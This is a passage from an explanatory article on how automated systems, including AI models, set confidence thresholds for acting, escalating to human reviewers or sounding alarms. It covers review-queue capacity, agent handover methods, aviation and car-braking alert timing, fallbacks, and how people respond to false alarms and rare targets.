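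To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the sentence about accuracy and found which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. Individual figures are rough because the method infers these estimates from behaviour and some of the escalation curves were uneven.

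An overconfident model can still be cautious. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of any model, but escalated most of the time. Correcting a model's confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that it will escalate the right cases. On moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, whatever accuracy the prompt stated, which seems reasonable for questions without an agreed answer.

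The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model made the correct choice between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
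| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely improved Qwen's choices unless it could also reason at length before answering. Even with both, it chose wrongly about one time in five.

Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used worked examples to train Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which was not in its training data, and across several wordings of the costs.

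However, the prompt still gave the model the accuracy figure. Without it, the model was right about 84% of the time. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that number. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model to apply the formula, which a line of ordinary code could do, but estimating the probability of being right remained difficult.

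### When the queue overflows

All of these formulas assume that a reviewer is available. Suppose an AI system moderates 200 posts an hour and escalates 10% of them to one moderator, who needs 4 minutes for each. The moderator receives 20 cases an hour but can handle only 15, so the backlog grows by 5 cases an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 40 posts are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 2 hours and 40 minutes.

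The highest share of cases one reviewer can keep up with is 60 / (cases per hour × minutes per case), which here is 7.5%. A sensible target is lower because cases arrive unevenly. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary a lot.

| Share escalated | Cases per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
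| 5% | 10 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 6% | 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 7% | 14 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 10% | 20 | 133% | keeps growing |

An increase from 6% to 7% adds only two cases an hour but more than triples the wait. The system might therefore look fine in a pilot and fail after a small rise in traffic. Reviewers under this pressure may also spend less time on each case, which lowers q.

A result in Hellman and Raviv helps with planning because it gives an upper limit on the share of cases a system will escalate. If the probabilities are accurate and the system escalates whenever its confidence is below t, it has more than a 1 − t chance of being wrong on each escalated case. The share escalated therefore can't exceed the system's overall error rate divided by 1 − t. A system that would be wrong 2% of the time on its own can't escalate more than 40% of its cases at a threshold of 0.95, or more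 than about 13% at 0.85. The real share may be far lower.

If the queue is too long, the team can hire more reviewers, make each review quicker, improve the system or lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold means valuing the reviewer's time more highly. If an error does 100 units of harm and the reviewer is always right, moving from 0.95 to 0.85 is right when asking a question does 15 units of harm instead of 5, because each question now also delays everybody behind it in the queue. OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short.

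### Setting the threshold from a budget

A team can also decide what share of cases it has the capacity to escalate and choose the threshold that produces that share, without working out the costs. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system hands work from a small model to Claude Opus 5 rather than to a person, but the method would be the same with a human reviewer.

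The small model first attempts practice tasks alone. The system gives each attempt a risk score, which measures whether the model's internal activations look more like those from its past failures or its past successes. To hand over 30% of tasks, the designers set the threshold at the score that 30% of the practice tasks exceeded. An agent gets a new score at every step, and a single score above the threshold is enough to hand over the task, so the designers use the highest score from each practice task. A threshold based on the scores from all the individual steps would hand over too many tasks.

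The system can also hand over a task before the small model starts. Suppose the budget allows it to hand over 45 of every 100 tasks, and the check at the start hands over 20. The check during the work should then hand over 25 of the remaining 80, or about 31%.

With four small models on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, LEASH completed 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more tasks than a system that handed over the same share at random. The gain was largest with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which handed over 64% of tasks to Opus 5. Together they succeeded on 73.7% of tasks, while Opus 5 alone succeeded on 72.9% and cost more. However, nearly half of Qwen's gain over random handover came from a separate feature that checks on Opus after the handover.

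A review budget is easy to plan around, and it needs scores that rank the cases well rather than accurate probabilities. It doesn't show whether the cases below the threshold are safe to leave to the system. If next month's cases are harder, a fixed threshold will send more cases to reviewers than the budget allows. If the team adjusts the threshold to stay within the budget, the workload stays constant but more errors get through. As with a cap on false alarms, calculating the cost ratio that the budget implies is worthwhile.

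The risk score also predicts failure, not how much handing a task over would help. Handing over a task that both the small model and Opus would fail wastes part of the budget.

### Several agents sharing one person

People increasingly run several AI agents at once. One agent building a sales report might need to ask which time zone defines a business day, while another working on an online checkout needs to ask the same person whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Wang, Liu and Wang studied how to coordinate such requests in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026).

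In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search old records, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on that information. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model includes a penalty for each search, interruption, answer and delay.

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no priority score computed for each task separately can always put the right question first. Their example has three tasks and a person who is always available.

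| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 against 6.14 for answering B first. When C joins them, the person should answer B first, at a cost of 7.36 against 7.65, even though A and B haven't changed. C can get its answer only from the person, and B almost certainly needs the person too, so answering A first makes both of them wait. A will probably get its answer without the person while the person is answering B, which leaves the person free for C. So no score that rates each task on its own can give the right order in both situations.

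Calculating the best plan for many tasks at once takes too long, so Wang, Liu and Wang solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. The difference between a pair's penalty and the sum of its two tasks' separate penalties shows how much the tasks delay each other by sharing a person. Suppose the person is available half the time and both agents can only wait for an answer. If delays carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The controller adds up these penalties to estimate the total for the whole group, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

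On 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible plan. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once before asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

Most of these savings are possible without coordinating the agents. A policy that sensibly weighs searching against asking for each task, but ignores the delay it causes to others, came within 1.2% of the best plan. Coordination saved only 1.1% compared with that policy. In a separate simulation, the benefit of coordination grew from 2.3% with 4 tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone who runs three agents loses little by letting each decide when to ask, but a team that runs dozens would benefit from a shared queue.

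The simulations also show that asking more questions is sometimes better. An agent with other work to do can ask early and carry on while it waits, but one with nothing else to do may be better off searching first. In one of the paper's examples, one extra piece of work for the agent raises the chance from 50% to 75% that the person has to answer. Letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer themselves can also lower the total burden, even though it makes them ask more readily.

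A trial with GPT-6.1 Sol agents doing purchasing tasks gave similar results. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, coordination saved 11% on average compared with letting each agent decide separately, though the savings varied widely across the ten groups of tasks. When searching was still expensive but the person was always available, coordination saved nothing.

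The model leaves out an option that real agents often have, which is to act on their best guess and redo the work if it is wrong. It also assumes that the person's answers are always right and that whether the person is available now is unrelated to whether they will be available a moment later. In practice, people tend to answer several questions in one sitting, so it helps for agents to have their questions ready.

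## Deciding when there is little time

Collecting more evidence and asking a person both take time, and an action can lose its value while a system waits. A car doing 80 km/h with good brakes on a dry road needs about 31 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on. If it starts braking 40 metres from a dark shape in its lane, it stops short, but if it waits for a clearer picture and starts at 20 metres, it hits the shape at about 47 km/h. A fast system therefore has to choose when to act as well as how sure it needs to be.

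### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide from evidence that arrives piece by piece. His sequential test keeps a running likelihood ratio, multiplies it by the ratio for each new observation, and compares the result with two bounds. Above the upper bound the system acts. Below the lower one it treats the case as harmless, and in between it takes another observation. For a chosen hit rate and false-alarm rate, the bounds are approximately

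upper bound = hit rate / false-alarm rate

lower bound = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a radar reading is strong 80% of the time for a real obstacle and 20% of the time for a harmless scene (invented figures). Each strong reading multiplies the likelihood ratio of obstacle to harmless scene by 4, and each weak one divides it by 4. For a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the system decides when the ratio rises above 90 or falls below 0.1. It therefore brakes once it has had four more strong readings than weak ones, and stands down once it has had two more weak readings than strong ones. On average, it takes about three readings to clear a harmless scene and six to decide when the obstacle is real. A test with a fixed number of readings would always need 11 to match these error rates.

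Wald's test has no deadline, though. In this example, the test still hasn't reached a decision on 13% of real obstacles after eight readings, and by then the car may no longer have room to stop. The test also assumes that the readings are independent. A steel plate that returns a strong echo will probably do so again a twentieth of a second later, so four strong readings in a row may be little more evidence than one.

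### Why the bounds should close in

When an action loses value over time, the two bounds should move towards each other and meet at the last moment when acting is still worthwhile. Early on, waiting for another reading loses little and may settle the matter. At the end, no time is left for another reading, so the system has to pick the option with the lower expected loss.

This example uses the same radar readings and treats a crash as being as bad as 20 needless stops. Braking now prevents all of the harm from a crash, braking after one more reading prevents 90% of it, and after two more, 60%. After that it is too late. The table shows the best bounds on the probability of a real obstacle.

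| Moment | Stand down below | Brake above |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| After one more reading | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| After two more readings | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The designer calculates the last row first. Braking at that point prevents 60% of the 20 units of harm, or 12 units, so the expected-cost rule gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 12), or 7.7%. For the row above, the designer compares braking at once with taking one more reading and then applying the last row's threshold. The same comparison, using the thresholds already calculated for the later rows, gives the threshold for the first row.

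If the first estimate is 10%, the system waits. A strong reading raises the probability to 31%, and the car brakes. A weak one lowers it to 2.7%, so the system waits again and brakes only if the last reading is strong, which brings the probability back to 10%. The system therefore brakes after the last reading at the same probability that made it wait at the start. Following these bounds has an expected loss equivalent to 0.69 needless stops, compared with 0.90 for braking immediately and 1.17 for always waiting for both readings.

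The final threshold is higher than the 4.8% that would apply if braking still prevented all the harm. As the action becomes less useful, a higher probability is needed to justify risking the same needless stop.

### The best moment for an alert

James Kuchar, an aeronautics researcher at MIT, drew this trade-off as a curve. It resembles an ROC curve, but each point represents a moment when the alert could sound. The vertical axis gives the probability that an alert at that moment would succeed, meaning no accident would follow. The horizontal axis gives the probability that it would be unnecessary, meaning no accident would have happened anyway.

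*Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) uses the example of an aircraft approaching a mountain. Depending on how the autopilot is set, the aircraft will either climb over the mountain or hit it, and the alerting system has no access to that setting. An early alert would almost certainly succeed but might well be unnecessary, so the curve plotting the probability of success against the probability of an unnecessary alert starts near the top right. If the aircraft keeps flying level, the point moves left as the need for an alert becomes clearer, and later drops as the room to climb shrinks. Once a crash is unavoidable, both probabilities are zero.

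The ideal point is the top left corner, where an alert is certain to be needed and certain to work. A system can get closer to this point when the aircraft is more predictable and has better escape options. On the diagonal, a safe outcome is equally likely with or without the alert. Below it, the alert makes an accident more likely, for example by sending the pilot into the path of another aircraft.

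An earlier report, *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000), compares alerting rules for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. The Precision Runway Monitor alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the approach paths, or is about to. A NASA design alerts pilots when it predicts a near collision. A design from MIT calculates the probability of a collision if the threatened aircraft turned away and climbed immediately. It doesn't alert while that probability is below 1 in 1,000, because the escape route is still safe and more evidence may show that the aircraft doesn't need it. Alerting at that threshold protects the escape route, but if the runways are too close together, even normal approaches could trigger alerts.

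An alerting system that holds back now can still alert a second later, and one that has told a pilot to climb can change the instruction. Many systems nevertheless evaluate each option as if it were final, comparing doing nothing for the rest of the encounter with starting a fixed escape manoeuvre and never changing it. Winder and Kuchar's 2004 method includes the later chances by treating alerting as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. The designer supplies a value for each outcome, a model of how the aircraft move and a model of sensor errors, and a computer works out the rule with the best expected result.

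Taking later chances to act into account can justify waiting longer, which reduces unnecessary alerts. If the aircraft's two possible paths separate while there is still room to climb, the system loses nothing by waiting until they do. The calculation is useful because real paths seldom separate so clearly. Winder and Kuchar found that, in simulated encounters between two aircraft, their rules could match or beat rules from existing design methods on both accidents and unnecessary alerts.

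### How ACAS X computes its rule

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, uses the same approach. Its designers assign a very large penalty to a near collision and much smaller ones to issuing an alert, strengthening an instruction, or reversing it from "climb" to "descend". A motion model gives the probabilities of each aircraft's next movements and allows for the seconds a pilot may take to respond.

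A computer then works backwards from the moment the aircraft would pass each other, as in the braking table. For each combination of relative altitude, climb rates, time left and current instruction, it stores the expected penalty for every possible instruction. About once a second in flight, the system estimates how likely each of these situations is, weights the stored penalties by those probabilities, and picks the instruction with the lowest weighted penalty.

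Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 5 (invented figures). Alerting now would leave a 0.1% chance of a near collision, for an expected penalty of 5 + 1 = 6. Waiting a second and then acting optimally would leave a 0.2% chance of a near collision but only a 40% chance of needing an alert, for an expected penalty of 2 + 2 = 4, so the system waits. Ten seconds later, alerting would leave a 0.2% chance of a near collision, for an expected penalty of 5 + 2 = 7. Waiting would leave a 1% chance of a near collision and a 90% chance of needing an alert, for an expected penalty of 10 + 4.5 = 14.5, so the system alerts.

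The rule is optimal only under the model used to derive it. Sensors may have errors that the model leaves out, and pilots don't always follow instructions. Engineers therefore test the rule on many simulated encounters and adjust the penalties until collisions and alerts are both acceptably rare. The final penalties reflect the alert rate the engineers wanted as well as harm.

### Automatic emergency braking

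Carmakers made a similar argument about timing when they objected to the US braking rule. They warned NHTSA of more "phantom braking" for hazards that aren't there, and said early braking could interfere with drivers' attempts to steer. Honda wanted the brakes to act as late as possible so that drivers could still steer around an obstacle. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, added that above about 35 km/h, avoiding a crash takes longer by braking than by steering. Braking early would therefore give up a later chance to steer.

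NHTSA replied that few distracted drivers could use that chance safely. It cited an experiment in which an obstacle suddenly appeared from the side while the next lane was free. When the obstacle was 1.5 seconds away, 43% of drivers only braked, 57% braked and steered, and none only steered. At 2.5 seconds, 14% only steered. These results support braking as the usual response, though a driver who was already planning to change lanes may still not want it.

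NHTSA's evidence on false alarms is weaker. It pointed to a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid that avoided every collision with stopped and slower-moving vehicles at the required speeds. When the vehicle in front braked hard at 80 km/h only 12 metres ahead, the Corolla avoided contact in two of five runs and touched it at about 5 km/h or less in the others. These tests show that one car could come close to meeting the rule on a test track, but they don't measure how often it would brake unnecessarily on real roads. NHTSA concluded that manufacturers now limit false alarms mainly by making their systems less responsive at high speed.

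The two false-activation tests, with the steel plate and the parked cars, also cover few conditions, and none with rain, fog or darkness. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the official text of the rule, testers run both in daylight on a dry, even surface, with and without the driver braking. False alarms matter more because manufacturers are not allowed to give drivers an off switch, except in police vehicles and in some situations such as towing.

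Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024) reported that carmakers expected NHTSA's rule to cause more needless braking while the agency was still investigating existing cases. One investigation, opened in February 2022, covered about 416,000 Teslas and followed 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. That is fewer than one complaint per 1,000 cars, though many drivers probably never complained.

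Investigators often can't tell whether a particular stop was unnecessary. Winder and Kuchar point out that an alert changes what happens next, so nobody sees what would have happened without it. NHTSA considered requiring cars to record data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h, but decided against it. Bosch, a supplier, had objected that such recorders can't show whether the system's decision was reasonable. Volkswagen had objected that judging this would usually require camera footage, which most current cars can't store. Without that footage, regulators will find it hard to learn whether the threshold is set correctly.

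As of early December 2026, the legal deadline for most manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. In November, NHTSA proposed extending it by two years. The proposal is open for comment and will apply only if the agency adopts it. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the industry asked a federal court in January 2025 to review the rule, but the case was on hold from the following month and had not resumed by April 2026. A road-safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls the extension "an unnecessary delay".

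### When no person can answer in time

A person has to notice an alarm, understand the situation and act, and then the action needs time to work. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 60 metres. Averages for different conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, and drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers in a simulator who were told to take over when there was no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

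An alarm timed for the median response would come too late for about half of people, so designers should plan for slow responses. Suppose 95% of operators respond within 6 seconds and the action needs another 2 seconds to work. The alarm then has to sound 8 seconds before the harm. If the evidence at that point is too weak to justify an alarm, the system needs a safeguard other than the operator. By contrast, in the US tests that include a driver's braking, the pedal is pressed one second after the warning, which represents an attentive driver.

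The operator of Uber's test car in 2018 had much less time than that. Uber had built in a one-second delay to guard against false alarms, and according to the NTSB's final report, the alert sounded only after that delay, about 0.2 seconds before impact. It signalled that the car was starting to slow down gradually. The operator got no warning a second earlier, when the system found the hazard.

The software had also wasted most of the time since the car first detected the pedestrian, because each time it reclassified the object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Waiting improves a decision only if the system keeps the evidence it gathers. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, but this was inactive while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The system avoided the collision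 in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A stop button is little help when an emergency lasts one second or the system has no safe state. The article sets no minimum response time. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft mostly come under separate laws.

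### Fallbacks

A safe default is what a system does when it can neither decide nor ask. For example, a factory robot that loses track of a worker stops moving. When snow blocks the sensors of an automatic brake, the US rule requires a warning light, and the driver continues without the system's help. This is reasonable because the driver is already in control, but it would not work in a car without a driver.

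A default can also be wrong for the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres.

Some systems have no safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a ventilator can't simply switch off. As the MIT runway rule suggests, such a system could keep checking that at least one escape route is open and act before the last one closes. This fails if the system misjudges the route or two systems choose conflicting escapes. To prevent such conflicts, collision-avoidance systems on airliners coordinate their instructions.

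A partial action can give a system time to collect more evidence. If a car at 80 km/h brakes lightly for one second and then brakes hard, it stops about 9 metres sooner than if it had waited that second without braking. If the hazard turns out to be a plastic bag, the driver has felt only a gentle tug. But the car still needs about 13 metres more than if it had braked hard at once, which may be too far to avoid a collision.

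Carmakers made a similar proposal to NHTSA. In tests, their cars would have to avoid contact at speeds up to about 42 km/h, but above that they would only have to slow down before hitting the vehicle in front. NHTSA refused because only about 1% of deaths in rear-end crashes happen on roads with limits of 40 km/h or less. Reversing an action also doesn't always undo its harm. A bank can release a payment that it blocked by mistake, but the customer may already have missed the deadline for buying a house.

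A cap on how many actions a system can take per minute helps when the danger comes from many small errors. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. A cap on orders would have given staff more time to find the fault. Designers can calculate the cap from the time staff need to respond. For example, if a company could tolerate 50 wrongly sent emails and its staff need 10 minutes to notice and stop an AI agent, the agent should send no more than 5 a minute. A cap doesn't help if a single action can do unacceptable harm, or if a real emergency needs many actions at once. Several agents can also exceed the intended total while each stays within its own cap.

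Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when a measurement crosses a set level. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% during the day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Even a short pause may help. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, an automatic halt stopped trading in a major stock-index contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards.

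However, people may try to act before a halt takes effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the scheme. A common explanation is that the limits were so close together that traders rushed to sell after the first halt because they feared the second would stop them from selling.

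## How people respond to alarms and how that moves the best threshold

People learn how often a system's alarms are true and respond accordingly, so a designer who assumes they will answer every alarm can choose the wrong threshold. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which students saw real events far more often than a driver or a nurse would, so it is a better guide to the way people adapt than to how much they adapt.

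### Compliance and reliance

Compliance is acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance is taking no action when it is silent. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in 2001 in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Participants in the paper's experiment partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were but kept responding to uninformative ones.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. In the worked example with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1 in 100, 14% of alarms are true at the best threshold, but 99.6% of silent periods contain no event. A sensible person would doubt the alarms but spend little time looking for events between them.

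*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people separate the two. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no help, and the rest had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. Two others were right in only 60% of trials, one because it gave false alarms and the other because it missed failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

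| Aid | Time to respond to a true alarm | Students' d′ for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| False alarms only | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| None | 0.91 seconds (no alarm) | 3.03 |

Misses had no effect on compliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's alarms as fast as to the perfect aid's, but they tracked the target less well because they were also watching the gauge. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and students with the false-alarm-prone aid would have done better overall without it. Even before any alarm sounded, they tracked the target worse than students with no aid, apparently because they were checking the gauge, which they could have ignored since this aid never missed a failure.

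The groups had only eight students each, and the aid gave false alarms in an extreme 32 of 40 harmless trials. But a later experiment with less extreme errors found the same asymmetry. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, guided by a red or green signal. In two of the groups, the green signal was right 90% of the time. Students in these groups relied on it when 95% of red signals were correct, but hardly at all when only 75% were. Changing how often the green signal was right had no clear effect on how students responded to the red one.

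A common explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to see the whole system as unreliable. This can't fully explain the asymmetry, because the students in the later experiment got feedback after every answer, which made both kinds of error equally visible. The asymmetry also didn't appear in an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, described below, where participants kept relying on silence even when 90% of alarms were false, perhaps because they had no other information to check. Designers should probably assume that false alarms will weaken both responses when people can check for themselves.

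### Why people stop answering

When many alarms are false, people answer later ones slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Getty and colleagues measured how quickly participants responded to warnings while also doing a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties for both. Responses were fast when most warnings were true, mostly slow when few were, and a mixture in between. The change to slow responses came somewhere between predictive values (the share of warnings that were true) of 39% and 25%.

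The participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the payoffs in the experiment, so responding slowly isn't necessarily a mistake. In the worked example, though, misses are so harmful that a person should answer every alarm. People may not answer every one if they feel each interruption themselves and seldom see the harm from a miss.

Many people answer only some alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% answered all alarms or none.

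Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found less matching. In its first experiment, 56 students did quality control in a simulated chemical plant while also ordering supplies. The alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate were the same for every group, but base rates differed, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. When at least 70% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 participants answered nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and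 3 answered nearly all. So if a team answers half of its alarms on average, some members may be answering almost every one and others almost none.

The second experiment let 80 new participants check whether an alarm was true, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most of them and made the right decision after 98% of alarms. When 70% of alarms were true, they checked less often and were right only 82% of the time. Checking took time from the other task, and the groups with the least reliable alarms placed about a fifth fewer orders than in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to 14 seconds in a third experiment changed little, but a heavier workload in a fourth did affect how people responded.

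This is good evidence for showing people the data behind an alarm. A reviewer with a queue of suspicious payments has time to check that data, but a driver with two seconds to brake doesn't, so collision warnings can't rely on such checks to prevent the cry-wolf effect.

People's response to a false alarm also depends on whether they can see why it happened. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested different collision warnings on 64 drivers in a simulator. In two of the systems, only 29% of warnings were about real threats. One gave its unneeded warnings at random, while the other gave them in response to something the driver could see, such as a car parking ahead. The random warnings reduced trust and compliance, but the understandable ones increased both. A warning about a steel plate in the lane may therefore harm trust and compliance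 less than one on an empty road, although both count as false alarms. Developers could record the two kinds separately. The simulator drivers heard far more warnings than people do on real roads, where a field test recorded about one per 100 miles. Even understandable warnings may become annoying in the long run.

### Accepting wrong advice

People can also trust a system too much. Automation bias means accepting a system's output without enough checking, which includes missing what the system failed to flag. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognized cause of bad outcomes.

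Skilled people can have reasons other than laziness to accept wrong advice. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) reviews studies in which computer prompts helped weaker readers of mammograms but made better readers miss more of the difficult cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a good reader notices something odd, hesitates, and takes the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong. A weaker reader would have missed the cancer anyway, so the computer's miss does no extra harm. This suggests that testing a tool only on beginners could hide some of the harm it does to experts.

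Extra false alarms can also make people miss events that the system doesn't flag. Gadala and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which more false prompts on mammograms led readers to miss more signs of cancer in the areas without prompts. The prompts may have drawn attention away from the rest of the image.

The same person can dismiss true alarms and accept false ones. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment were slow to answer true alarms, but they still went along with 35% of the false ones. Raising the threshold may help if people dismiss alarms because too many are false, but lowering it may help if they miss whatever the system misses. Developers need to know which failure is more common among their users before they change the threshold.

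People who avoid automation bias may still make less accurate decisions than the machine. In the experiment with blurred digits, the better signals had a d′ of 3.0. Students who saw both the signal and the image reached only 2.1 to 2.3, so they would have done better by always following the signal.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, found a similar loss. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared the participants' performance with seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements, from weighting each by its accuracy to settling disagreements with a coin toss. The participants did far worse than the best model and came closest to the two least efficient ones.

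These are simple tasks in which the person usually has no information that the aid lacks, whereas a radiologist may know the patient's history and an engineer may know that a server is down for maintenance. Even so, the radiologists in the chest X-ray study described earlier were right 92.3% of the time with AI help, compared with 92.0% for the AI alone. A reviewer's approval is weak evidence of added safety unless someone has shown that the reviewer makes decisions more accurate.

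### Reviewers who see few real events

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss at least 40% of targets when no more than 10% of images contain one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), studies have also found the effect in experts such as radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for hazards. *The message matters* cites estimates that initial breast screening misses 20% to 40% of cancers, and evidence that the rarity of cancer is one of the causes.

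One possible mechanism is that people raise their own threshold when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses such shifts across many experiments. Signal detection theory predicts a shift for anyone who tries to make as few errors as possible, whether misses or false alarms. With a d′ of 2, such a person would miss 16% of targets if half of the images contained one, and 54% if a tenth did. The shift does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is for cancers and bombs.

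This creates a problem for systems that escalate doubtful cases. In the earlier example with two cut-offs, only 5% of the cases sent to the reviewer are real events. If the reviewer misses 40% of these instead of none, the total cost rises from about 650 to about 1,300, more than the 1,197 for the machine alone. With these costs and cut-offs, sending cases to the reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer misses less than about a third of the real events. Trained reviewers with time to study each case may do much better than untrained searchers, but a designer shouldn't assume they will.

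The effect is hard to remove. In one series of experiments, researchers tried seven remedies, including making people search more slowly and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they were right. This also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people were lowering their threshold rather than seeing better.

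A team could try to make reviewers expect real events more often by mixing past cases with known answers into their queue and giving feedback on them. Real events should make up a large share of these cases, because an occasional one may not change what reviewers expect. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if misses are much more harmful.

The prevalence effect can also make a reviewer's test results misleading. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how prevalence affects radiologists, using a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. In real screening the share is well below 1%. A reviewer's hit rate on a test set like this may be higher than in normal work, so teams should measure reviewers' accuracy by hiding a few known cases among their ordinary ones.

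### One threshold for machine and person

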